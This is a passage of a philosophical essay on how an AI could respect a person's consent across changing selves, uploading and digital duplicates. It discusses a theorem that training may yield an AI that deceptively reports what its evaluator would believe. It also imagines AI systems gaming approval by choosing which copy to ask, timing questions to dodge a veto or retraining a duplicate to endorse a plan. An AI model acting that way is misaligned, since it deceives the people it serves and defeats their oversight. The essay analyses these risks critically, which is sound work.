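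As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluator may then have different preferences from everyone in the world she is judging. A restless Ana who evaluates a placid life also faces Paul's problem of not knowing what that life is like. The safeguard prevents the later self, who must live with the result, from judging her own world. Her testimony could still count as evidence, but if the evaluator knows so little about that life that she simply accepts the testimony, the plan is again being judged in hindsight. Short steps reduce this danger, because each year Ana has to judge only the following year.

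Delegates may also have a reason not to be candid. Suppose the AI predicts that Ana in year 100 would conclude that it should never have started the cure. The AI would then choose differently on Monday, and that later Ana would never exist. If she understood this, she might prefer to say that all was well.

### What the 2026 theorem rules out

The procedure needs an AI that answers Ana's questions honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee such an AI.

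A *causal influence diagram* represents the AI's surroundings as a network whose nodes stand for facts, decisions and scores, and whose arrows show what affects what. A fact is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. An AI is robustly capable if its decisions get the best possible training score under every change of conditions. An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that answers with whatever its evaluator would believe.

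The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method does not favor any of the AIs that are robustly capable in the training conditions over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

Suppose Ana trains her AI on 1,000 ordinary days, and correctly judges whether she was well on each one. An honest AI would agree with all her judgments, but so would an AI that had learned to report what Ana would conclude from the footage. The two differ only on days when something harms her without her noticing, and she could not have included such days in the training because she would have labelled them wrongly.

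A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn the pattern of the mistakes, every robustly capable AI will be an evaluation simulator. Suppose Ana mistook sedation for good health on 50 of the 1,000 days. An honest AI that was right every time would score 950, while a simulator would score 1,000, so training would favour the simulator.

The paper's title overstates the theorem. Friedl and colleagues show only that a simulator may result, and they give no probability. They also show that an honest AI will always be truthful if it is capable and well informed enough, so rewarding correct answers is not pointless. The result covers only training methods that depend on the AI's behaviour. Developers might also use interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, to give feedback on how it reaches its answers, and Friedl and colleagues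 hope that others will test this. However, they assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If the AI had concepts that people lack, it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

Christiano and colleagues had already described the same danger in 2021, under the name "human simulator". They tried to make training favour honest AIs, such as by penalising answers that take a long time to compute, but for each simple method they found a case where it might fail. The theorem makes their worry precise but does not show that every remedy must fail.

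Ana could not rely on the delegation procedure merely because her AI had always answered correctly before. If the AI were a simulator, it would tell her on Monday that Tuesday's Ana was well whenever the footage would have convinced her. She might then choose a delegate whom somebody had drugged. Doctors who could examine the real Ana on Tuesday would have no way to examine this delegate, who exists only in a prediction, and the AI would base every later step on predictions of what the delegate would say.

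Shorter plans have the same problem. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an exchange on an online forum, the Alignment Research Center hopes to train AI systems to take actions that people like, and to elicit the AI's knowledge when it understands something its overseers do not. Even a single approval from Ana means less if the AI might leave out a fact that would have changed her mind.

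### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should begin by doing what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him, so the AI should act on what he would ask for if he were better informed.

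In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the delegates are people who might really live, and each one chooses the next. Yudkowsky's method goes straight to an idealised person who will never exist. This avoids a long series of approvals in which Ana's values could drift, but it also removes the intermediate people who could explain to one another why they changed their minds. The idealised Ana may want things that make no sense to Ana at 40.

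Yudkowsky calls this gap *distance*. It is short if Ana would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, medium if she would first need long education and argument, and long if the conclusion is incomprehensible to her. He suggests that as distance grows, a "yes" should lose weight much faster than a "no". If there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, that may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. It probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. The AI could therefore heed a warning from an incomprehensibly wise Ana not to copy her, but it would give little weight to her wish for a million copies.

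This resembles the view that authority weakens as a person changes, except that here the later self loses authority over the present. Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky came to doubt that such rules belonged in the system's starting design. He worried they would make it too hard for people to replace the design with something better.

He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Ana's horror at a prediction of year 1,000 would therefore be weak evidence that the plan had gone wrong. He still does not want programmers to trust the system blindly, so he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could stop the AI but not steer it, by looking at the predicted outcome and answering only yes or no.

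Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people who claim to know what their friends really want. He says that between humans, the matter is settled if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere. He thinks that a vastly more powerful AI calls for different precautions. But a doctor could not impose the cure on Ana because a wiser Ana would accept it, and it is not obvious why an AI should be allowed to do so because it predicts better. The AI is more likely to be right about what she would want, but she still has not consented.

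Another risk is that the AI can predict the idealised Ana only by simulating her in such detail that the simulation might itself be a person. Yudkowsky hopes the AI can predict general features of people's wishes without such detail, but he admits a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results.

The proposed AI would look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes of many people, rather than serve Ana alone. It would leave options open where those wishes diverge. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm preference among 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky decided against starting from each person's wishes separately, partly because the programmers would have to get the rules for combining them right for ever. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated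 only the current mind of an infant or a person with Alzheimer's disease might find no wish for what others would consider a rescue.

The collective approach lets other people's wishes for Ana affect what the AI does. Thomas Cederborg objects that individuals would have no meaningful influence over whether the AI adopted preferences about them. He directs much of his criticism at versions that settle disagreements by negotiation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, includes a 2023 note in which Yudkowsky accepts a narrower point of Cederborg's. It concerns a negotiation in which a lottery makes one of the parties dictator if they fail to agree.

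Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If everyone else would create a good future, a lottery that picks a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent the whole future in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from such a lottery. Arbital also describes coherent extrapolated volition as too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI and better suited to a second.

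Cederborg's wider objection still applies if the starting point changes. Most people's extrapolated wishes might include a rule against living for a thousand years. The rule would end Ana's life, but her opposition would be only one among billions. He suggests counting a preference about someone only if it expresses concern for her well-being or if she would approve of counting it. That would stop people from using the AI to punish Ana, but it would protect her less from neighbours who sincerely think she would be better off placid, since they are concerned for her well-being. She would also need a rule about who decides what her well-being consists of.

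Yudkowsky's 2004 paper partly answers worries of this kind. He argues that programmers who wrote fixed rights into the AI would be imposing their own morality on everyone, and he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that humankind's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway, but Ana would have no way to insist on one. Christiano and colleagues' procedure gives her more control because she chooses the first delegate herself, although AI systems that work for other people would still affect her.

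### Letting each moment choose its successors

Both proposals treat Ana as someone who lasts through time. A short online post, *existential self-determination*, replaces lasting persons with "moral-patient-instants", each a mind that matters morally, considered at a single moment. Ana on Monday morning is one of these, and she has wishes about which minds should exist next. She probably wants one of them to be very like her. She may also want others to exist, and perhaps to have the same say. The AI weighs the wishes of all existing minds against one another and against limits such as the available computing power, then brings the next set of minds into existence.

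On this account, an ordinary person is a series of such moments, each of which generally wants something like the next to exist. A continuous life is one option among several. A mind could instead ask for two successors, and there would be no further question about which was the original. Likewise, the AI asks the restless Ana of Monday whether she wants a placid successor, and nobody has to settle whether Ana survives the cure.

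Parfit also thought that identity was not what mattered, but he thought that what did matter was psychological links, which hold whether or not anyone wants them to. The account here makes survival depend mostly on the earlier mind's wishes. This makes it flexible, but also seems to make survival too easy. If Ana asked for a successor exactly like Napoleon, with none of her memories, few people would say that she had arranged to survive.

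Consent becomes hard to describe. Ana on Monday morning cannot permit the AI to do something to her on Tuesday, because another mind will have replaced her by then. She can only ask for a certain successor. That successor did not agree to anything, though the post adds that the AI should probably create only minds that would retroactively consent to existing. Gradual drift also stops being a loss to anyone, because there is no lasting Ana to suffer it, even if only 30 per cent of her connectedness is left after 120 steps in which every mind got the successor it asked for.

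The account also limits what people can care about. According to the post, people can want everyone to see a green Moon, but they can't want the Moon itself to be green. Dworkin's sailor wanted his wooden boat to last after his death, and by this standard the AI could satisfy him only by giving later people the experience of seeing it. Many people would think this failed to give him what he wanted.

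The post leaves open how the AI would find out what a momentary mind values. Some of Ana's wishes may take longer than a moment to form. She took weeks to decide about the cure, changing her mind several times and talking to people who disagreed with her. On any one morning she might have said something different. To learn what she wanted, the AI would have to consider a longer stretch of her life, which would mean treating her as a person who lasts at least that long.

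## Which future people count as continuations

An AI that treats Ana as someone who lasts has to be able to recognise her later. Suppose that in year 100 a voice from a computer says, "I am Ana, and I approve." If the speaker is a person and the next step would alter her mind, the AI needs her permission whether or not she is Ana. But normally only Ana, or someone who continues her, could release the company from promises it made to Ana when she was 40, forgive it for mistakes in the cure, or spend Ana's savings on the next stage of the plan.

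### Similarity and causal history

The speaker might remember Ana's life, argue as Ana did and make the same jokes without being Ana, because machines can now produce this kind of resemblance. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, imagine a chatbot that runs on millions of computers and writes so much like a particular person that it might fool even that person's close friends and family. If such resemblance were enough to make a speaker Ana, millions of copies of a chatbot could each be Ana.

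Researchers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked people to pick out his answers to philosophical questions from the model's. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, report that even experts found this difficult, and that participants who were not philosophers did no better than chance.

A better test is to ask where the speaker's memories came from. An old objection to defining identity by memory is that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory presupposes identity. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the term *quasi-memory* to avoid this circularity, and Parfit applied it to Jane's recollection of Venice. A quasi-memory is accurate only if it depends causally, in the right kind of way, on an experience that somebody really had.

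Suppose that Ana broke her grandmother's vase as a child and never told anyone. An upload made from a scan of her brain seems to remember this, and the apparent memory depends on the real event through the traces in Ana's brain. Now suppose that an AI instead uses Ana's diaries and messages to build a woman who matches her, and invents whatever they leave out. This woman seems to remember Ana's first day at university, which Ana described in her diary, and getting soaked in the rain that evening, which the AI invented. Even if Ana did get soaked, the woman's apparent memory of it isn't a quasi-memory, because the real rain had no part in producing it.

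The memory from the diary is a borderline case. If Ana had forgotten the day, reread her diary and begun to picture it, most people would not say that she remembered it again. Parfit was more permissive and allowed any cause. In his best-known example, a machine scans and destroys a traveller's body and builds a new one on Mars. As Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, the traveller's memory of stepping into the machine has an abnormal cause, but Parfit accepted it. He still required *some* cause, so a woman who matched Ana in every detail by coincidence would not continue her.

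The right causal history isn't enough either. Karpus and Strasser suggest that a reader who sincerely adopts an author's beliefs carries on a "sliver" of the author's personhood, but a reader who adopts Parfit's beliefs doesn't become Parfit. They also imagine a faulty teleporter that turns an astrophysicist into a flat-Earther. If it changed enough other things about her, she would be gone, even though everything left in the new person's mind came from hers. A continuation of Ana therefore needs many connections to her, and they must come from her.

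The AI's overseers can apply the same test to a single opinion. Suppose the AI builds the upload faithfully from the scan, except that it makes her enthusiastic about the plan. She may well count as a continuation of Ana, since almost everything else in her mind comes from Ana. But the AI created her approval, so anyone checking her statement has to trace where her approval came from, as well as her memories.

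Similarity is normally good evidence of a shared history. If a stranger knows what is under the pear tree, the simplest explanation is that she buried it. This inference is much weaker when an AI has read everything Ana wrote. But the vase is in none of her records, so if the upload says where the pieces are and somebody digs them up, that strongly suggests that her memories came from Ana's brain. To show that nobody altered her afterwards, people would also need a record of the scan and of every later change, preferably kept by someone other than the company that wants her approval.

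A future person could sincerely claim to be a continuation and be wrong, because people can lose track of which memories are theirs. Karpus and Strasser describe a project in which a group of Berlin artists reconstructed five years of a woman's life from her Google searches and filmed an actress re-enacting it. The woman found much of the result strikingly accurate. When she met the actress, she eventually asked to stop because her memories were getting mixed up with the performance.

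### Two claimants who disagree

None of these tests can choose between two copies of the same upload. Suppose a technician copies Ana in year 100 and runs one copy in Lisbon and the other in Oslo. Both know about the vase. After a year of different experiences, the Lisbon copy approves the next stage of the plan and the Oslo copy objects.

The two future people cannot both be numerically identical with Ana. If each were the same person as Ana, they would be the same person as each other, and one person would both accept and reject the plan. Choosing only one of them would also be arbitrary, since each has an equally good claim to be Ana.

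In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick held that a later person is Ana only if she is Ana's *closest continuer*. Ana's characteristics must have caused hers, she must be close enough to Ana, and nobody else may be as close or closer. Nozick illustrates this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who fled the Nazis. Suppose three members keep meeting in Istanbul, believing that the others are dead and that they themselves are the Vienna Circle. After the war, they learn that nine others have been meeting in America. Nozick thinks the American group was the Vienna Circle and the Istanbul group only an offshoot.

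On this rule, the Lisbon and Oslo copies tie, so neither is Ana and nobody can speak as her. If the Oslo copy had lost a few more memories in copying, the Lisbon copy would be Ana, and only she could speak as Ana. That seems too small a difference to decide who can speak for Ana. The Lisbon copy's right to speak also depends on a computer in Oslo that she may never have heard of. An AI that foresaw the disagreement could get Ana's approval by switching on only the Lisbon copy.

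David Lewis, another American philosopher, kept identity in a different way in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He thought of a person as a series of momentary stages joined by psychological relations. Two such series can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, the Lisbon Ana and the Oslo Ana were both present all along, so two people signed when Ana signed at 40. Each copy can truthfully say that she agreed to the plan, and each can now speak for herself. One drawback is that the number of people who signed depends on what a technician did a century later. Another is that when Ana said "I" at 40, she could not mean only one of them.

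Lewis also applied his account to Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible and whose old memories gradually give way to new ones. If connectedness becomes too weak after 137 years, a limit Lewis chose arbitrarily, then Methuselah's life contains many overlapping people, each lasting 137 years. With the same limit, nobody who was present when Ana signed could still exist after year 137 of the plan. The person in year 1,000 could not say that she had agreed to anything at 40, even if nobody had ever copied her.

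Parfit argued that we can decide whether Ana's copies continue her without deciding which one is Ana. In his example, surgeons move each half of a patient's brain into a different body. If only one transplant had worked, the patient would have survived, and it is hard to believe that the success of the other makes the outcome as bad as death. Only one future person can be identical to the patient, but Parfit thought that what matters in survival can be preserved in both. On this view, each copy continues Ana as fully as it would if it were the only one.

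This makes more sense of the case than Nozick's rule, because making a second copy takes nothing away from the Lisbon Ana's own relation to Ana. It also gives two people a legitimate claim to Ana's affairs, with no way to rank them. Each can release the company from what it owes to her, but neither can spend all of Ana's savings alone, and the AI can't report the Lisbon Ana's yes as Ana's yes. How to weigh and combine their answers is a separate problem.

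Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that related AI instances may share rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property. They compare this with holding people responsible today for what they did when younger, and note that two instances may be more closely related than distant stages of one human life. With the invented figures used earlier, each copy would still have about 4,800 of 5,000 connections to the upload the technician copied a year before, but only about 125 to Ana at 40. The copies are therefore much better placed to speak for each other than Ana was to speak for either.

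Even so, the Lisbon Ana and the Oslo Ana are now two people, and Nozick, Lewis and Parfit could all agree on that. The Lisbon Ana's consent permits the AI to change only her, however alike the two are.

### Whether an upload can continue a human being

All this assumes that an upload can be a continuation of Ana. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that an emulation of a human brain can be conscious, and that the person emulated can survive as the emulation, much as someone survives a coma and wakes up. They think consciousness depends on the right computational structures and processes, which silicon could support as well as neurons can. They add that moving someone from one computer to another can satisfy her interest in survival and need not be objectionable if she consents.

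Defenders of the biological account can accept that an upload would be conscious and still deny that she would be Ana, since an upload is not an organism. Wang (2026) presents uploading as a paradox: if the upload is not conscious, its continuation is meaningless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". Defenders of uploading would reject the second claim. Wang argues for it on the grounds that consciousness is too deeply embedded in the physical conditions that produce it to be transferred by copying its structure.

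Jeff McMahan thinks that people have reason for self-interested concern mainly where the same brain continues to function, whether or not the whole organism survives. Iglesias and colleagues discuss two of his examples. In one, a soldier is ordered on a mission that means certain death, but his superiors let him have an exact replica made first and choose which of them goes. McMahan suggests that most people would send the replica. In the other, a nuclear missile will hit the Pentagon within a minute, and an employee there has just enough time to send her data to a machine in Alaska that will build a replica of her. McMahan thinks most people would rather leave a replica than die without one.

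Iglesias and colleagues conclude that it may make sense to have some self-interested concern for a replica, though less than for one's own future. The missile example is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the employee might want a replica for the sake of her children. Parfit could also answer, as Karpus and Strasser believe he would, that the soldier is mistaken. But if Ana shares the soldier's attitude, she has a reason to postpone uploading for as long as her body can keep her alive.

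Philosophers are more likely to think that a person would survive teleportation than uploading. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Among those who answered the question about a teleporter that uses new matter, 35.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 40.1 per cent towards death. For replacing a brain with a digital emulation, the figures were 27.5 per cent for survival and 54.2 per cent for death.

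The uploading figures come from only about 1,000 people, most of whom had volunteered to answer extra questions. They are also lower than one might expect, given that 43.7 per cent of respondents favoured a psychological account of identity and only 19.1 per cent a biological one. Some supporters of psychological accounts may think survival requires a persisting brain, and others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious. The question was also about survival, not what matters in survival, so a follower of Parfit could answer "death" and still think that uploading was about as good as living on.

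Before Ana agrees to be uploaded, she should know that experts are split and that many think it would end her life. An adult can accept a treatment that may kill her, but an AI that described uploading simply as a way of living longer would be hiding that risk. The AI could not settle the question by asking the upload afterwards, because the upload would remember being Ana and feel sure that she had survived, whichever view was correct.

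In *What counts as death?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks such worries rest on a mistake. He believes that in an important sense he stops existing every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves because they will share his personality and carry on his projects and relationships, much as he cares about friends. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would regard it as teleportation and not mind. If someone made many copies, he would be all of them in the sense that he cares about them, but he would not literally be any of them, just as he is not literally his future selves.

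Karnofsky offers this as a description of how things feel to him, and it does make uploading less frightening. But consent is as hard to explain on this view as it was for momentary minds, since people cannot consent to surgery on behalf of their friends. Karnofsky could reply that closeness gives each self some authority over the next. He would then have to hold that this authority weakens as a person changes, which would make the upload's claim to be Ana partly true.

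### Language models trained on one person

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, but companies already sell chatbots that imitate particular people. Iglesias and colleagues call them digital doppelgängers and ask whether they could serve the purposes for which people want longer lives. They distinguish between wanting to go on having experiences, wanting to finish projects and leave a legacy, and wanting to keep up relationships. If current and near-future language models have no experiences, as they assume, a doppelgänger could not give Ana more of her own life to enjoy, but it might finish her book or comfort her family.

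They call the link between a person and her doppelgänger Relation D. Like Parfit's Relation R, it involves matching beliefs, desires, memories and traits, but the doppelgänger has no conscious experiences. In their version of the missile story, the machine in Alaska has broken down, and the only alternative is a device that trains a language model on everything the employee has ever written or said. They are not sure whether she has a self-interested reason to press the button. They tentatively suggest that people may have most reason to care about a future being with the same functioning brain, then about a conscious being psychologically continuous with them, and then about a doppelgänger.

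Each relation comes in degrees, so a strong case of a lower-ranked relation can outweigh a weak case of a higher-ranked one. For example, a writer with Alzheimer's disease may reasonably spend her last lucid months training a doppelgänger to finish her novel, since her future self will probably be unable to.

The same reasoning applies to a doppelgänger trained on Ana at 40 and never updated. In year 1,000, it would resemble Ana at 40 far more closely than her living descendant would, and if the two disagreed about the plan, Ana at 40 might well prefer the doppelgänger's answer. But if the doppelgänger has no experiences, nothing in the plan can be good or bad for it, it has no rights over Ana's descendant to waive, and nobody is approving when it outputs "I am Ana, and I approve". Its output could at most help predict what Ana would have said.

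Several replies appeared with the article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, finds it plausible that doppelgängers could help with some of these aims, but holds that they will matter when they are conscious. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) argues that using them for legacy and relationships can be self-defeating. If the writer wants to have written her novel herself, a machine that writes it for her does not fulfill that wish. Häyry and Sukenick (2025) go further and argue that nobody can create doppelgängers ethically.

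In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski doubt that each person would have only one doppelgänger. A family might want one with the person's homely manner and private memories, while a museum would want one that knew the person's public work but none of their secrets. A third might carry on unfinished projects, with the person's skills and values but few personal memories. They ask which of these fragments would be most us. If the AI consulted Ana's doppelgängers about the plan, the one built for her projects might favour it because it would advance her work, and the one built for her family might not, so whoever chose which one to consult could determine the answer.

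In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) asks who controls the dead once such systems exist. If the company that runs Ana's plan also owned her doppelgänger, it could retrain the model to endorse the plan after she died, when she could no longer object.

Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025) point out in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* that widespread use could change the standards by which people judge the technology. For example, they think grieving partly determines what a person has lost, so people who grew up talking to chatbots of dead relatives might understand death differently. Such people might also accept a chatbot's claim to be Ana without hesitation, but their acceptance would be poor evidence for the claim, since the chatbots they grew up with would have helped to shape their judgment.

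A larger group, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), has since looked for common ground. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, they argue that people should treat digital duplicates as tools for particular contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), came out of a September 2025 meeting of experts in Singapore. They propose a framework based on harm and proportionality, with four supporting values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each can vary between fields such as medicine, education and entertainment.

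Information permission is the closest of these to consent, but it is narrower than the consent Ana's plan requires, because letting a company train a model on her letters does not make the model her representative. And if duplicates are tools for particular contexts, her permission to make one for her grieving family would not cover using it to approve a medical procedure.

Other proposals make consent more central. According to Karpus and Strasser, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm include consent among their conditions for permissible duplication, along with value, transparency, risk and context. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who worked on both the doppelgänger article and the consensus paper, said in Sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that people should always obtain consent before making a personalised language model. He added that the law did not then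 prevent them from making one without it.

Dennett's agreement with the researchers who imitated him shows how specific such consent can be. It barred third parties from using the model and required that the model not be kept after his death. He died in 2024, and the researchers deleted it. If the model had been a continuation of Dennett, they would have needed to ask whether his earlier agreement could bind it. Dennett had called such replicas counterfeits, so he presumably would not have thought the model was someone whose consent they needed.

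## Whether approval should be yes-or-no or a matter of degree

Once the AI has worked out which people continue Ana, it has to turn their answers into a decision. They may disagree, and some are much closer to her than others. The AI could require a yes from everyone who counts, or it could weight their answers, add them up and go ahead if the total is high enough.

Three things might come in degrees. The first is a person's standing. Ana at 50 might deserve more say than someone in year 1,000 because she is more closely connected to Ana at 40. The second is how strongly a person approves. The person in year 1,000 may love the plan while Ana at 50 barely tolerates it. The third is the AI's confidence that someone continues Ana at all, which may be lower if the company has lost the records of her scan.

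Low confidence and low standing are easy to confuse because either could lead the AI to discount what someone says. Finding the lost records would raise the AI's confidence that the speaker continues Ana, but it wouldn't change how connected she is to Ana. An even chance that she continues Ana doesn't give her half of a continuation's rights. She either has the right to release the company from its promises to Ana or doesn't, so the AI should look for the records before relying on her word. That search wouldn't help if she were certainly a continuation but only faintly connected to Ana.

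### The case for a yes-or-no answer

Consent seems to be all or nothing. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, describe the standard picture, on which consent is either valid or invalid, so it makes no sense to say that someone's consent was 70 per cent valid. Valid consent makes an act permissible by removing duties that the other person would otherwise have. If Ian lets Tom touch his hair, Tom no longer has a duty to Ian not to touch it.

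A yes-or-no decision can rest on considerations that come in degrees. A jury must convict or acquit, but the evidence it weighs can be stronger or weaker. The fact that a surgeon must either operate or not therefore doesn't show that the patient's approval must also be yes-or-no.

Institutions need rules that people can apply. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) explains that most legal systems use a judgement of capacity to sort patients into those who make their own medical decisions and those for whom somebody else decides. Doctors can wrongly leave a vulnerable patient unprotected or override one who could have decided, but they still don't give partial weight to the decision of a patient with middling capacity. A yes-or-no rule is also easier to check. Ana's family could find out whether anyone with a veto had refused, but they might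 struggle to audit a weighted sum.

The best reason to give each self a veto is that it protects one whose refusal would be outweighed if approval were added up across selves. Nine contented selves could then outweigh one who is about to lose her memories. Viganò, who gives all of a person's selves equal moral worth, has a reason to resist this, because earlier selves have more power over later ones only because time runs in one direction. Viganò adapts the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, and gives each later self a right to an "open present", in which she can abandon earlier plans. Other moral considerations can outweigh this right, but it does not weaken as a self becomes more distant.

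Bajaj and Tomlin reject the standard picture. In their main case, a man threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with a third person, who overhears the threat, and she agrees. They accept that the third person may go ahead because it will save her life, and that it would have been wrong to do so if she had refused. But they call her consent only *partially valid*, meaning that it weakens his duty not to have sex with her without removing it. The need to save her life outweighs what remains of that duty, though he still wrongs her and should regret it. If the threat had required her only to say yes, then saying it would already have saved her, and the weakened duty would be enough to forbid the sex.

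So partially valid consent is never enough on its own, and there must also be a compelling reason to act. One objection is that this takes away the woman's power to ensure that nobody wrongs her. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that the standard picture also limits her, because under it she cannot say that she consented and was still wronged.

Nobody has coerced Ana, but consent that has lost force over a century might work in the same way. If a fault left the upload unable to answer, the AI would have only what Ana said at 40. Her old consent could weaken the AI's duty not to alter the upload's mind. Together with the need to save her life, that might be enough to allow the AI to repair the fault. It would not allow the AI to copy her, because nobody needs a copy. The answer in each case is still yes or no, but the strength of the consent affects how strong the other reasons must be.

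### The trouble with cut-offs

A rule that gives some selves a veto has to specify which ones. Connectedness fades gradually, so any cutoff will separate selves who are almost exactly alike. Suppose only selves with connectedness above one half had a veto. On the invented rate of forgetting used earlier, Ana's connectedness to herself at 40 falls below one half after about nineteen years, when she is losing roughly one of her old connections every four days. She could have a veto on Tuesday and lose it on Wednesday because she had forgotten a single detail, such as a dentist's name. An AI that expected her to refuse could avoid the veto by waiting until Wednesday to ask.

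An arbitrary cut-off is harder to accept when more depends on it. Defenders of cut-offs can point to the voting age, which is somewhat arbitrary but has to be set somewhere. That is a fair defence of a line that does little harm, since someone who just misses an election can vote in the next one. Ana, however, would lose her veto for good, possibly over whether she goes on existing in anything like her present form.

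### Pettigrew's weighted average

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued, and he did not know which values to use in deciding. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The present self decides on behalf of the group, and should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

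V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and P(s) is how likely the present self thinks it is if she chooses *a*. Each U is how much one of her selves values that outcome, and each α is that self's weight. The weights can vary between outcomes, but they add up to 1 within each.

The formula uses only the present self's probabilities. Beliefs aim at the truth, and Pettigrew argues that a reasonable person's current beliefs already take account of what she learned in the past and may learn later. But if the present self used only her own values, the other selves in the group would have a complaint against her.

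In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. Police work would make her value conformity more, and she would then value being a police officer at 10. If she chose conservation work instead, she would still value it at 5. If only her present and future selves count, and her present self has weight α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5. The police job is worth more if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. So Aneri should join the police if her present self has a weight of 0.70, but not if it has a weight of 0.72.

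The method works only if all the values are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining values on different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Ana's cure raises this problem, because her placid later self may call something "quite nice" that her restless self would have called wonderful. The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the options, so Pettigrew proposes describing them in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves will ever care about. If a later self will care whether anyone may copy her, the AI would have to specify this when it asks Ana about "uploading".

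The main objection concerns where the weights come from. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, but does not think rationality requires this. He also rejects a requirement to weigh all selves equally, because it could alienate a person from her own decisions.

In a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Susanne Burri argues that Pettigrew's theory offers little practical guidance because it allows almost any weighting of present and future values. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The theory can favour signing or not signing, depending on the weights. Giving more weight to the selves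 closest to his present self favours signing, which may seem right. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same weighting favours committing herself to the portraits, although it seems at least reasonable to give more weight to the better values she will have later. Pettigrew's theory allows that weighting too. Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

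The freedom to set the weights may be harmless when someone is deciding about her own pension. It matters more if an AI sets them, because the AI may then be able to choose the result.

Past selves might have a claim that does not depend on closeness. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and study, then suddenly came to care about physics instead. Her earlier efforts helped her get a place to study it. Pettigrew thinks that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves owes their wishes some weight. If Ana at 40 spent her savings on the plan and went through a painful cure, the upload in year 100 might have to give her wishes some weight, though not obey them, even with little or no memory of her.

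Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite Pettigrew's theory in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, where they argue that AI systems should not freeze people's values. In their mathematical model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a record of her values. At every step, the assistant mixes a fraction of her current values into the old record, so the record is a weighted average over her past selves. If the assistant did this once a year with a fraction of one tenth, her values from ten years ago would count about a third as much as this year's, and her future values would not count at all. Tomašev and colleagues find that a strong pull towards such a record can keep people from adapting when circumstances change. An engineer who chose the fraction for technical reasons would also be deciding how much weight each past self gets.

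### Four stages of Ana

An example shows how much the two methods can differ. The numbers are illustrative and assume that Ana forgets more slowly than in the earlier calculations. In it, Ana fully supports the plan at 40. At 50, cured and contented, she would rather it stopped there. The upload and the person in year 1,000 both like the plan. The AI predicts all this correctly.

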